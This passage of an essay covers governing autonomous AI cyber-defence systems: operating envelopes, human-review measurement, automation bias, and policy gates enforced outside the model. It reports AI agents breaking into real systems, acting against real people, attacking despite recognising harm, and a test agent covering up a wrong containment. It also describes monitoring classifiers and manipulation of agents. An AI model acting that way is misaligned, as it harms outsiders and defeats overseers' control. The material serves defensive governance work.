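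Finally, the rule compares only two options, and a smaller action is often better than either. Suppose that ending all administrators' sessions would cost 100,000 if the alarm were false and would prevent 2 million of the 3 million in damage that revoking every login would prevent. This smaller action beats waiting once p exceeds about 5%. Revoking every login beats the smaller action only when p exceeds about 66%, compared with the 40% needed to beat doing nothing. An organisation that has not prepared smaller responses may therefore justify a drastic one when a smaller one would have been better.

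### Writing the limits down

The organisation next has to record its decisions in a form that software can enforce and an auditor can read. In 2023 Lohn and colleagues called for authorisation thresholds that match the risk of the decisions an agent may make, perhaps similar to the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars. The *SecODD* framework (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) adapts the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which a self-driving car may drive itself, such as motorways in dry weather.

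The equivalent for cyber defence is an operating envelope, the declared set of assets, times, data and actions within which the system may act alone. Kang and colleagues write it as ODD<sub>sec</sub> ⊆ A × T × D × P, where A is the asset classes, T the time windows, D the data sensitivity levels (not the damage in the decision rule) and P the permitted responses. The product contains every combination of the four, and the envelope is the subset that the organisation allows. For example, the organisation could allow the system to isolate a test server on a quiet night but not during a software migration. Four asset classes, four time windows, three data levels and seven responses make 336 combinations, so most organisations would write rules for groups of them.

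The framework includes this example for a company's SOC:

| Dimension | Inside the envelope | Outside it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | Non-production devices; sandboxed accounts | Production administrative roles; customer-facing services | Isolation or revocation outside the envelope needs two approvals |
| Times | Supervised normal operation; approved periods with few changes | Maintenance, migration, deployment and change freezes | The system only advises if information about planned changes is missing or out of date |
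| Data | Public, internal and low-sensitivity | Sensitive personal data; trade secrets | Sessions that touch sensitive data need explicit authorisation in advance |
| Responses | Observe, alert, slow traffic, isolate one machine | Revoke credentials across the organisation; change policy across several customers | A forbidden action counts against the organisation in an audit |

The example is cautious, and each restriction has a drawback. The defence system may only advise during maintenance and migrations, when legitimate work resembles an attack and causes many false alarms, but an intruder who learns the schedule can strike then. The asset row is also ambiguous. A clerk's laptop serves no customers directly, but she needs it to do her job, so the organisation would have to specify whether it counts as production.

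Yazdinejad and colleagues propose a similar "autonomy envelope" with two useful additions: a limit on how long an autonomous action may last unless a person renews it, and a safe fallback for when sensors fail or confidence drops. The time limit ends a mistaken isolation even if nobody notices it, but it may also end a correct one too early.

SecODD also defines four control states. In the advisory state (s0), the system proposes actions and a person approves them. In the reversible state (s1), it acts alone if rollback can finish within a set time, for example when it quarantines one machine. In the high-impact state (s2), it takes disruptive actions that people have authorised in advance and must review afterwards, such as freezing an account that a critical program uses. In the halt state (s3), the system is suspended and keeps only minimal authority. Alarms, human overrides and failed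 integrity checks on updates can move the system between states.

Each of the first three states has its own tier of obligations. An advisory system (T1) needs only ordinary AI governance. A reversible system (T2) also needs a risk assessment, a means of override, logging, rollback and safety updates. A high-impact system (T3) must meet all of SecODD's audit conditions and needs formal authorisation, independent validation, financial cover and reporting to a registry. The tiers reflect what an organisation must do given the system's powers, not how advanced the system is, so a buyer should not treat T3 as better than T1.

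The states mostly match the four classes of action, except for the most disruptive actions: s0 is "after approval", s1 is "alone" and s2 is "alone with later review". SecODD assigns T3 actions, such as credential revocation, to a state that allows automatic action, but it also requires two approvals for T3 actions that affect identity. An organisation using the framework would need to specify whether those approvals cover a type of emergency in advance or each action as it arises.

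Kang and colleagues tested SecODD by reasoning through two hypothetical incidents, so there is no evidence yet that it reduces false containment on a live network. SecODD also has no formula for setting the envelope's boundary. The cost threshold can supply one. The envelope then includes the result, along with limits on irreversible and simultaneous actions, which the threshold does not cover.

### When severe signs widen the envelope

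A fixed envelope can prevent the system from stopping ransomware on a production server. SecODD therefore allows temporary extensions to it, depending on the severity of the incident, the trustworthiness of the supply chain and how recent the attestation is. An attestation is a cryptographic check that a component is running the expected software. For example, a severe sign of ransomware and a recent attestation may let the system isolate a production server that is normally off limits.

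Attackers can deliberately produce signs of a severe compromise. Renaming thousands of files on a payment server, or forging log entries about it, might cause the defence system to isolate the server. Attesting that a sensor is unmodified offers limited protection, because the sensor will still accurately record activity that an attacker has staged.

A staged alarm also shows that p is ambiguous. The threat is in one sense real, because an intruder is present, but isolating the payment server costs 50,000 and may stop nothing. The decision rule works only if p is the chance that this particular action will prevent the damage, not the chance that an attacker is somewhere on the network.

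Yazdinejad and colleagues propose nearly the opposite response to high stakes. Their system would escalate to a person and restrict its own actions if time ran out, confidence fell too low, or the estimated risk or effect on outsiders rose too high. The two proposals conflict partly because severity can mean the damage from the attack, which is a reason to act, or the damage from the response, which is a reason to ask a person first. Both are high when ransomware hits a payment server. An attacker could also exploit the restrictions by triggering them with a diversion, then attacking while the defences wait for a person.

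An extension is easier to defend if an attacker would have to deceive several independent sources to obtain it. In one scenario, Kang and colleagues recommend requiring two independent signs of ransomware before containment. At least one should come from a source that the suspected machine cannot write to. The extension should also cover one named response on one machine, expire after a few minutes and alert a person immediately. A successful deception would then cause one short outage. Banning extensions would prevent even that outage, but real ransomware could keep encrypting files until someone answered the alert.

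### How much autonomy to allow

The most restrictive official position is the joint guidance of May 2026, in which ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. Agents should have human approval before taking high-impact actions, such as resetting systems or deleting critical records. The guidance allows autonomy to grow in stages, but an agent approved for low-risk work must not be able to move on to riskier work by itself.

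The agencies advise this caution because language models make plausible mistakes, attackers can manipulate them with planted text, and agents can act faster than people can monitor them. Tests offer limited reassurance because the methods are immature and agents may behave differently under evaluation. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports the British agency's view that an organisation is not ready to deploy an agent whose actions it cannot understand, monitor or contain.

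These are strong reasons to doubt p, but the guidance covers agents of every kind, including ones that approve purchases or answer customers. It tells organisations to put resilience and reversibility before "efficiency gains", which is sensible when doing without an agent only slows a purchase, but in cyber defence doing without one may let a theft succeed. The guidance is also mainly about agents built on language models, so an organisation could still use a fixed rule to isolate laptops.

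Australia's own guidance for defenders, *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* from ASD's ACSC, allows more autonomy but would limit autonomous actions to those that are narrow in scope, preapproved and reversible. It describes AI that carries out several response playbooks at once during a surge of attacks, while people oversee the high-impact decisions. In uncertain cases, the AI would propose containment for a person to review. The guidance allows this much because attackers use AI to move faster and at greater scale, which strains teams that rely on manual work.

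The same document calls for human approval of "high impact or state-changing actions". Isolating a laptop changes its state, so a strict reading would forbid the narrow autonomous containment that the document appears to allow. The two passages are compatible if approval given in advance counts, and an organisation following the guidance should record that interpretation. The Australian agency also led the joint guidance and refers readers to it, so the two documents differ more in subject than in principle.

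Others want defenders to go much further. Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, subtitled "It's Time to Take AI Off the Leash", argues that autonomous AI lets defenders detect and remedy threats at machine speed. Ted Miracco, chief executive of Approov, told CPO Magazine that defence at human speed can no longer stop attacks at machine speed. In November 2026 Microsoft's *Autonomous AI Cyberattacks* promoted "governed, agentic defense" built with the company's security products and Azure cloud. Approov and Microsoft, like CrowdStrike, sell security products. A seller gains when a customer decides to automate and usually bears only part of the loss when a containment goes wrong.

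Governments, which have no product to sell, also want wider autonomy. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, envisages that Cyber Shield's agents will not necessarily need human intervention, according to Computer Weekly. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the American government promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI", according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. Two months later, two American agencies and the NCSC signed the guidance that confines agents to low-risk tasks. These positions are compatible if the guidance describes what is safe now and the strategies describe what governments hope to build. According to CPO Magazine, Cyber Shield is likely to begin by detecting threats and vulnerabilities, and automatic mitigation of breaches is a much longer-term goal.

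*Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from the US Army Cyber Institute, describes a drawback of caution that sellers leave out of their argument about speed. Organisations that do not trust agents delay using them, and so lack the experience they need to write good rules. Rules written without that experience may be too strict or too lax, while attackers face no comparable constraint. An organisation can start gaining experience before it gives an agent real power, by running the agent in shadow mode and comparing its choices with those of its analysts.

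Supporters of wide autonomy mainly argue that D is large and growing, while the agencies mainly argue that p is unreliable and C can be high. Both can be right, so the answer depends on the action. If faster attackers double the damage from waiting, the payment server's threshold falls from 20% to 11%, but the lower threshold does not help an organisation that cannot tell whether the true probability is only 5% when its system reports 30%. For the laptop, even a true probability of 5% is high enough to justify acting. Australia's limits therefore fit the evidence best so far, provided that "reversible" covers an action's consequences as well as the action itself, and that the organisation caps how many such actions the system can take at once.

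### Effects beyond the organisation's own network

A board can accept a risk to its own staff's laptops but not a risk to outsiders, so the cost of false containment should at least include outsiders' losses. If isolating the payment server costs the company 50,000 and its merchants another 100,000, counting the merchants' losses raises the threshold for acting from 20% to 43%. A company that counted only its own loss would act at 20%, and its merchants would bear most of the cost of its mistakes.

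Who decides on an action should also depend on its effects on outsiders, because counting these losses is not the same as getting outsiders' consent. Yazdinejad and colleagues would require the system to refer an action to a person when it affects another organisation's systems, involves a shared operator, blocks a wider range of traffic or uses deception. They also propose that neighbouring operators agree in advance on acceptable automatic actions, common terms and channels for warning each other. Such agreements suit power grids, where the operators already know each other. They are less suited to a company that blocks a range of internet addresses, because it may not know whom it is cutting off.

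Accessing another party's system is much more serious than blocking its traffic. Suppose the defence system traces the clerk's stolen files to a rented server abroad and could log in and delete them. The company has no authority over that server. Unauthorised access to a computer is a crime in many countries, including Britain and the United States, and good intentions do not generally excuse it. The server may also belong to another victim, because attackers often work through compromised computers to hide their location.

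Attribution, or establishing who is responsible, is therefore uncertain for both sides. The defender may not know who attacked it, and the server's owner may not know who entered it or why. Yazdinejad and colleagues point out that international rules on cyber conflict depend on human intent and on conduct attributable to a state. An automatic response by a private company may involve neither, since nobody chose the action when it happened. United Nations discussions on responsible behaviour in cyberspace have concentrated on states and barely cover such cases.

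The danger of escalation is greatest where the systems belong to rival states. Yazdinejad and colleagues warn that a neighbouring country could see the side effects of containment in a power grid as hostile, and that a machine-speed response may change the situation before diplomats can explain it. According to Just Security, decades of offensive operations between rival states have rarely led to serious escalation, partly because human operators calibrated the operations and could pause or abort them. That article mainly concerns attack agents, but a defensive agent that enters foreign systems would also remove this human control. The American strategy's promise to scale "network defense and disruption" groups two activities that need very different authority.

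Armed forces may have legal authority that companies lack, but delegating it to software raises further problems. The law of armed conflict requires commanders to distinguish military from civilian targets and keep harm to civilians proportionate, and both duties assume human judgement. Dotterrer and colleagues cite research suggesting that an agent can sometimes act in the spirit of that law without a person approving each action, and might avoid errors that people make under stress. They also find that no organisation has specifically addressed the new legal problems raised by autonomous AI. A private organisation should place any action that enters or alters a system it has no permission to control in the "never" class, and pass what it knows about the attacker's server to the hosting company or the police.

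## Making human review able to change the outcome

Requiring approval for an action reduces risk only if the reviewer can change what happens. The reviewer has to understand the proposed action, have the authority to refuse it, and respond in time. In SecODD, Kang and colleagues state that a dashboard counts as oversight only if a qualified person can understand and override the action within a set time.

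Human review fails this test in one of their hypothetical incidents. After maintenance, a company's clocks drift, and the one-time codes that staff use to log in stop working. An agent mistakes the burst of failed logins for an attack and revokes credentials across the whole organisation. The alert reaches a supervisor only after the revocation, too late to prevent it.

A reviewer's authority to override the system can also be merely formal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overseers know they may override the system, train on cases where it is known to be wrong, and be assured that overriding it will not harm their careers when managers measure throughput. An analyst whose manager counts completed requests has a reason to approve, because approval takes one click and a refusal usually needs an explanation.

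### Measuring the chance of intervention

SecODD turns oversight into a number, the intervention probability:

P<sub>int</sub>(s, t) = Pr[qualified override within τ<sub>O</sub> | s, t].

Here s is the system's control state (for example, whether it only advises or acts alone), t is the time, and τ<sub>O</sub> is the longest delay the organisation will accept. The probability depends on t because a team that answers within two minutes at 11 a.m. may take forty minutes at 3 a.m. The related measure, override latency, is the time a qualified person takes to override the system. A system passes this part of a SecODD audit if the 95th percentile of override latency is no longer than τ<sub>O</sub>, which means at most one override in twenty exceeds the accepted delay.

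Kang and colleagues would estimate the probability from logs of when staff acknowledged requests, tests of the override channel and records of who was on call. Real overrides are rare, so an organisation also needs drills. It can send reviewers a deliberately wrong containment proposal, unannounced and at a random hour, and record whether anyone qualified stops it in time. If they stop 18 out of 20, the estimate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 70% to 97%. That interval is too wide to prove that the arrangement is good, although twenty drills can expose a bad one.

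Acknowledgement logs alone make human review look more effective than it is. A reviewer who approves everything within three seconds has an excellent response time but never overrides anything. The probability of intervention can be treated as the share of requests that reach a reviewer in time multiplied by the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer then refuses. Logs can supply the first figure, but measuring the second requires drills or experiments.

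### A staffing example

Suppose that two reviewers each need four minutes per request on average. At 25 requests an hour, they have 100 minutes of work for every 120 minutes available, so they are busy 83% of the time. If ρ is that fraction and s is now the mean review time, standard queueing theory gives the mean wait before a review starts as

W = s × ρ² / (1 − ρ²).

This is about nine minutes at 25 requests an hour and half a minute at 10. The last two columns below include the time spent on the review.

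| Requests an hour | Share of time busy | Mean wait before review | Answered within 10 minutes | Time within which 95% have an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 0.5 minutes | 89% | 13 minutes |
| 25 | 83% | 9 minutes | 52% | 37 minutes |

The wait rises steeply as the reviewers near capacity. At 29 requests an hour it would be 57 minutes, and at 30 the queue would grow without limit. At 25 requests an hour, a third reviewer would cut the wait from nine minutes to less than one.

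The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that review times follow an exponential distribution, and that both reviewers take requests in order and do nothing else. Real incidents violate the first assumption because one intrusion can trigger dozens of related requests at once. If 40 arrive together and each takes exactly four minutes, the two reviewers need 80 minutes to answer them all, even if no other requests arrive that day. Reviews also take longer when the evidence is confusing, and an attacker can deliberately lengthen the queue by setting off false alarms.

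The organisation can use these figures to decide which actions to leave to approval. Suppose the owners of a payment server will accept at most 15 minutes of delay before containment. Approval meets that limit at 10 requests an hour, when 95% of answers come within 13 minutes, but not at 25. If 15 of the 25 hourly requests are for isolating laptops, the organisation can let the system isolate laptops without approval, up to a cap, which leaves reviewers with 10 requests an hour. Automating low-impact, reversible actions gives people time to review the more disruptive ones. The organisation can relax approval for other types of action as drills and logs show that the system performs them reliably.

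### Whether analysts catch wrong recommendations

A reviewer's timely answer is useful only if the reviewer notices mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it deserves. In the most relevant recent experiment, Microsoft tested its own phishing agent. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, asked 167 professional analysts to classify 25 real emails each as malicious or not. One group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts with short rationales and was told how often such verdicts were right. A control group of 52 worked without the agent, and the other 59 saw the emails in the agent's order of priority without knowing that the agent had set the order.

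The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted two in each queue: a malicious email with a "not malicious" verdict and a harmless email with a "malicious" verdict.

| Planted error | Analysts who saw the verdict and got it wrong | Control group wrong on the same kind of email | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious email marked "not malicious" | 46% | 17% | 29 points (p = 0.001) |
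| Harmless email marked "malicious" | 54% | 48% | 6 points (p = 0.57) |

The first row shows strong automation bias: a false reassurance from the agent nearly tripled the share of analysts who missed a real attack. Bono concludes from the second row that analysts do not rubber-stamp "malicious" verdicts, but the trial is too small to settle that. Each analyst saw only one false "malicious" verdict, and the data are consistent with anything from a 13 percentage point drop in mistakes to a 25 point rise.

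The 54% figure is more important for containment, because wrong "malicious" verdicts lead to false containment. Analysts accepted more than half of these verdicts, and did almost as badly without the agent. The scoring may have contributed, since analysts earned four points for identifying a malicious email and one for clearing a harmless one. If reviewers refused 46% of wrong containments and 90% of requests reached them in time, the intervention probability would be only about 41%.

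Microsoft's product avoids the first problem by closing emails it judges harmless without showing them to anyone. Bono supports this, arguing that analysts mostly agree with such verdicts. But analysts who were wrongly told that an attack was harmless still caught 54% of those attacks, and nobody would catch them if the emails were closed unseen. Whether the time saved justifies missing those attacks depends on how often the agent judges a real attack harmless.

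Other evidence is thinner but supports the same conclusion. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) cites a test in which ten expert reviewers judged adversarial threat reports to be genuine as often as they did authentic ones, and calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated" safeguard in its field. None of these experiments involved approving containment on a live network, so the phishing figures, which come from a related task, are a rough guide.

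### Approval fatigue and loss of skill

Reviewers who approve many correct requests learn that approval is nearly always right. If 10 requests arrive each hour and two reviewers split them equally, each reviewer handles 40 in an eight-hour shift. If 1% of requests are wrong, each reviewer sees a wrong one about every two and a half shifts, and someone who approves everything without reading it is right 99% of the time. Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell AI agents, have told NIST, the US standards agency, that approval fatigue is a central weakness of human confirmation.

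A manager interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of SOC staff, said people could come to trust the language model because it works, and eventually "skip the review, because it's easier". ASD's ACSC lists "oversight fatigue" among the risks of AI in its guidance for defenders, and advises buyers to ask vendors how a product encourages analysts to challenge it.

Users who get used to approving an agent's actions do not necessarily stop paying attention. Anthropic's measurements of its own agents in use suggest that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often, perhaps because they move their attention from routine steps to suspicious ones. This strategy is reasonable for software development, where a user can often correct a bad step later, but poor for an action such as revoking every login.

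Loss of skill is harder to document. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research on office work in which people given fluent AI help felt a strong sense of understanding but learned the least. This research is about how people acquire knowledge and does not show that experts lose it. Still, analysts who only read prepared cases get little practice in building one, and they need that practice to notice missing evidence. An organisation can preserve this practice by having analysts investigate some incidents without the system.

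The same paper reports that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before they see the AI's recommendation. This could make approval more meaningful, but it takes time. In the staffing example, adding 30 seconds to each review would raise the mean wait from 9 minutes to 33 at 25 requests an hour, but only from 30 seconds to 44 at 10 requests an hour. Careful review is therefore practical only if the organisation keeps the number of requests low. Planting errors, as in the drills, also helps because it makes real errors seem more likely.

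### What the reviewer's screen must show

Kang and colleagues require the screen to show the proposed actions, the assets they affect, whether they fall inside the operating envelope, how uncertain the system is, what the playbook will do, whether rollback is available, and how to override. The reviewer also needs the evidence itself and its source. For a request to isolate the payment server, the screen might show:

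- **Evidence and source:** 4,000 files renamed in ten minutes, according to the server's own log, which an intruder on that server could alter. No independent sign of ransomware.
- **Context:** an approved data migration is due to run tonight.
- **Affected assets and consequences:** one server, and customers cannot pay while it is offline.
- **Uncertainty:** 30% estimated chance of an attack. Of past alerts rated near 30%, about one in five was real.
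- **Rollback:** staff can reconnect the server in three minutes but cannot recover lost sales.
- **Choices:** isolate, slow the server's traffic for ten minutes, refuse, or call the server's owner.

The migration entry matters most here. In another SecODD scenario, an agent mistakes an approved migration for ransomware and isolates a critical server. A reviewer who could not see the migration schedule might well have agreed with the agent.

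A fluent explanation is a poor substitute for this evidence. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem unaided. A persuasive paragraph may only make the system sound right, while a link to the relevant log entry makes the answer easy to check.

Software can help by collecting evidence. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion in a working SOC that gathers evidence from several systems and drafts reports, while the analyst makes the decision. If such a tool cut review time from four minutes to two, with analysts still checking each request, the mean wait at 25 requests an hour would fall from nine minutes to 25 seconds.

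After a reviewer decides, the screen should show whether the action worked. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) recommends recording the result separately from the approval, because a firewall error can prevent an approved block from taking effect. Otherwise a reviewer may believe a machine is isolated while the intruder is still using it.

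### Two approvers, advance approval, batches and silence

Dual approval means two people must agree before the system acts. SecODD requires it for high-impact actions that affect identities, customer-facing systems or several customers' policies. For credential revocation across an organisation, the two would be the SOC supervisor and the person responsible for the login system. If each independently missed 54% of wrong proposals, both would miss about 29%. The second person may defer to the first, so each should decide before seeing the other's answer. Dual approval also takes longer. If each person independently answers within the limit 90% of the time, both do so only 81% of the time.

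Advance authorisation with later review suits actions that cannot wait, if the written conditions are narrow enough for the approvers to foresee what they are accepting. A board that authorises "necessary containment" has set too broad a condition, because the phrase does not specify which actions are allowed.

Batch review lets one person decide on a group of related requests. If 40 laptops show the same malware, one decision can replace 80 minutes of queueing. But a mistake then affects all 40, so the reviewer should examine a few machines individually and release the batch in stages. Batch review is safer for reversible actions that have already been taken.

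Amazon Web Services documentation warns that if no reviewer responds, an approval workflow without a timeout or fallback can leave an agent waiting indefinitely. The joint guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners recommends that agents stop and escalate by default when uncertain. This is safe for most software, but a defence system that stops during a real attack lets the attack continue.

When a reviewer does not respond, neither approving nor rejecting the request by default works for every action. An attacker could plant false evidence at 3 a.m. and have the system take the payment server offline under default approval, or steal data at the same hour under default rejection. A better fallback is a smaller action that the organisation has already authorised. SecODD's alternatives to mass credential revocation include rate-limiting logins, requesting further proof of identity and blocking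 only the suspicious source. Meanwhile, the request should go to a second person and then a third.

Britain's NCSC suggests that organisations may want to run autonomous agents during office hours first, when more people can watch them, and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective (Turner, *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*). This is sensible for a trial, but in cyber defence it delays autonomy at the hours when reviewers are slowest and the system could help most.

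### AI reviewers as a substitute

A second AI model could review the first without tiring or sleeping. The joint guidance recommends approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and human approval as well for those with high stakes. AI review is fast by human standards, but it can still delay decisions. In *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026), adding a language-model reviewer raised the 95th percentile of decision time from 0.2 to 23 seconds. It doubled the cost of analysis and raised F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed attacks and false alarms, by only 0.004.

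In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a large company's network and let a language model close alerts it judged harmless. The model removed 90% of the false positives it saw, but also 31% to 44% of the attacks. Canale then added fixed rules that sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and limited what the model could close. The rules helped by narrowing the model's authority; they did not improve its judgement. With Gemini 4 as the reviewer, the model closed none of the 25 attacks left to it in three simulated networks, but it closed four attacks in three new networks.

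Agreement among several models helps only if they make different mistakes. If three reviewers each err 20% of the time independently, a majority is wrong about 10% of the time. If they share a model and read the same misleading log, they may all err together, which would keep the rate at 20%. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) finds that combining several models makes security recommendations more stable, but a stable answer can still be wrong. The paper recommends using language models as assistants within structured processes, not as sole decision-makers.

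Reviewers, whether people or software, also need the power to change the outcome. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated incident in which a lead agent isolated the wrong one of two gateway servers. An analyst agent found the compromised gateway in its own records, objected and asked the lead to isolate that one instead. The lead refused, and the wrong gateway stayed isolated. The analyst agent's final report named the right gateway in its text but the wrong one in the field for the contained host.

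The researchers had privately instructed the lead to cover up the truth, and the analyst could object but not veto, so this was not a fair test of approval by several agents. If the rules had required both to agree beforehand, the analyst's objection could have blocked the wrong action. The case therefore supports a veto that software outside the agents enforces, with disagreements going to a person.

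Giving a second agent a veto would still not ensure that it checks claims independently. Across more than 2,500 runs, Shekkizhar and colleagues found no agent that went back to a source unprompted to check another agent's factual claim. For moderate-stakes actions, an organisation should therefore require the second agent to retrieve evidence from a different source, and test it with the same drills it uses for human reviewers.

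### The case against human review at machine speed

Critics can argue that human review does harm even when reviewers are conscientious. Some intruders begin extracting data within four minutes of entry. In the staffing example, one review takes four minutes, not counting time in the queue. A system that has to wait for review lets these attacks succeed, and the reviewer may take the blame for a decision that came too late to stop them.

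The experiments strengthen this argument. The rule for acting before review assumed that a reviewer would stop every false containment. If the reviewer stops only a share q, waiting saves q × C instead of C, and the system should act first when p exceeds qC / (qC + D). For the payment server, with C at 50,000 and D at 200,000, the threshold is 20% with a perfect reviewer and about 10% when q is 46%. It falls further if reviewers also refuse some correct containments.

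The argument is convincing for laptops and single sessions, which the system can already handle alone. It is weaker for disruptive actions, because there are usually options between full containment and doing nothing, and a small automatic action can give a person time to decide on a larger one. Suppose the system immediately slows the payment server's traffic, and this prevents 90% of the damage that would occur during review. D falls to 20,000, and the threshold for isolating the server without review rises to about 53%.

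An organisation can also measure and improve q by sending reviewers fewer requests, giving them better evidence and running regular drills. If the drills show that reviewers still rarely refuse wrong proposals, or answer only after the damage is done, the approval step gives false assurance. The organisation should then authorise a smaller action in advance or remove the larger one from the system's powers.

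## Enforcing the limits outside the model

An organisation can write its limits into the model's instructions, for example by telling the model never to isolate a payment server. Such an instruction works only while the model interprets and follows it correctly. A limit is enforced only if it still holds when the model is wrong or an attacker controls the model. The limits on a defence system therefore belong in software, accounts and network equipment that the model cannot change.

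The NCSC took the same position in its interim advice of August 2026, telling organisations "do not rely on prompting alone", according to Turner. An agent may take its instructions too literally, and on a long task it may lose an important constraint when software compresses the text it is working from. The agency suggests repeating critical instructions and backing them with technical controls. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the agency also considers the safeguards built into models insufficient for riskier uses. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (Rahul Dev and Nath, 2026) gives one reason they fall short for agents that test security by attacking: designers built most guardrails for supervised chat with trusted input.

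Several AI agents exceeded their remit in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. At Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one test, according to its August incident report. Models can also break limits they understand. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often attacked even where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. None of these agents was a defensive system, and the tests ran with some safeguards off, so the rates cannot be applied to defensive systems. However, AISI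 (2026) also concluded that a test environment must prevent harm by models "regardless of whether they behave as expected", and that lesson does apply to defensive systems.

### Identity and permissions

Suppose that at 14:02 a language-model agent detects hundreds of files being renamed on host 42, an ordinary staff laptop, and proposes isolating the laptop. The proposal should pass through several controls, which the following paragraphs describe in order, using illustrative numbers.

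The agent first has to prove its identity. In joint guidance, ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys, keeping a registry of approved agents and denying access to any key not in it. This stops other programs on the network from posing as the defence system and lets staff revoke one agent's access without disturbing the others. But a genuine agent can still make a bad request. The agencies also warn of the "confused deputy", a trusted agent that someone with fewer rights manipulates into acting for them. The log entries then look legitimate because the trusted agent sent the commands.

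Permissions limit how much harm a bad request can do. To investigate host 42, the agent needs to read telemetry and submit proposals, but it does not need the credential that isolates machines. A proxy, which is a separate program between the agent and the security tools, can hold that credential and add it to approved commands. According to Turner, the NCSC suggests using such proxies and giving every credential the shortest workable lifetime. If the agent's own credential expires after 15 minutes, an intruder who steals it has at most 15 minutes to do whatever the agent could.

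These restrictions don't stop an agent that has another route to the same result. An agent with a command line and an administrator's login could switch off host 42's network connection without anyone's approval. Blocking the agent's network connections by default and allowing only the necessary ones, as the NCSC advises, closes many such routes. Before giving the system authority, its owner should also log in as the agent, try to isolate a test machine by every route except the proxy, and confirm that each attempt fails.

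### The policy gate

The request now reaches the policy gate, the ordinary software that allows, refuses or escalates each action. For isolation, its rule could be:

```
decide(request):
    if agent not in registry, or signature invalid:    REFUSE
    if action not on the action list:                  REFUSE
    if class(action) is "never":                       REFUSE
    if class(action) is "after approval":              ASK A PERSON

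    host = look up request.host_id in the asset inventory
    if host not found, or host on protected list:      ASK A PERSON
    if change calendar older than 15 minutes:          ASK A PERSON
    if change calendar shows work on host now:         ASK A PERSON

    if isolations in past 60 minutes >= 20:            ASK A PERSON
    if isolated share of host's group would pass 10%:  ASK A PERSON

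    reserve one place under both caps
    ALLOW for 60 minutes
```

The gate allows the request because host 42 is a laptop with no planned work, the system has isolated only three machines in the past hour, and only one of the 60 laptops in its department is offline.

The gate looks up host 42 in the organisation's own inventory. The rule does not use the model's explanation or its description of the laptop, because an attacker who has misled the model may have shaped both. A stricter version could also require a minimum score from a detector that the agent does not control.

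Checking the change calendar guards against the false alarm in one of SecODD's scenarios, where an agent mistakes an approved migration for ransomware. In Kang and colleagues' illustrative audit of this case, the system passes on evidence, human override and rollback but fails on its operating envelope, which did not include the migration. The system recovered quickly, but a calendar check could have prevented the outage. The gate treats an old calendar like a missing one because it may not list a migration approved ten minutes ago.

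The gate also has to make a new decision for each request. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that if software checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision after circumstances have changed. Simultaneous requests can also defeat a limit. If 500 requests arrive together and the gate checks them all against the same count of 19 machines isolated in the past hour, all 500 pass a cap of 20. The gate prevents this by reserving a place under the cap for each request before it considers the next one.

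The gate cannot determine whether host 42 is infected. It also depends on an accurate inventory and calendar. If someone has been running payroll from that laptop without telling anyone, the gate will treat the laptop as ordinary. The gate is also software and may have faults, which fall under the security of the whole product.

Some misbehaviour is hard to describe in a fixed rule. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a model that sorts behaviour into categories, which monitors agents for attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A classifier can catch misbehaviour that no rule covers, but it will also miss some and flag some harmless actions. On a live network, ending a task over a false alarm could interrupt the response to a real attack. A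 defence system could use a classifier as an additional check that can block or escalate a request, but never override a refusal by the fixed rule.

### Caps on speed and scale

The other conditions in the gate examine one request at a time, so they can't catch a mistake that repeats across many machines. If someone installs a faulty detection rule that matches 5,000 healthy laptops, each request looks as reasonable as the one for host 42, and without a cap the system might isolate all 5,000 within minutes. With a cap of 20 isolations an hour, it isolates 20 almost immediately and has to ask about the rest. The damage stays at 20 laptops if staff halt the system within the hour, but reaches 160 if nobody responds during an eight-hour night.

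Counting isolations over the past 60 minutes prevents the system from isolating 20 laptops at 13:59 and another 20 at 14:00, which a counter that resets on the hour would allow. Because each isolation is also limited to 60 minutes, no more than 20 laptops are offline at any moment unless a person renews some of the isolations.

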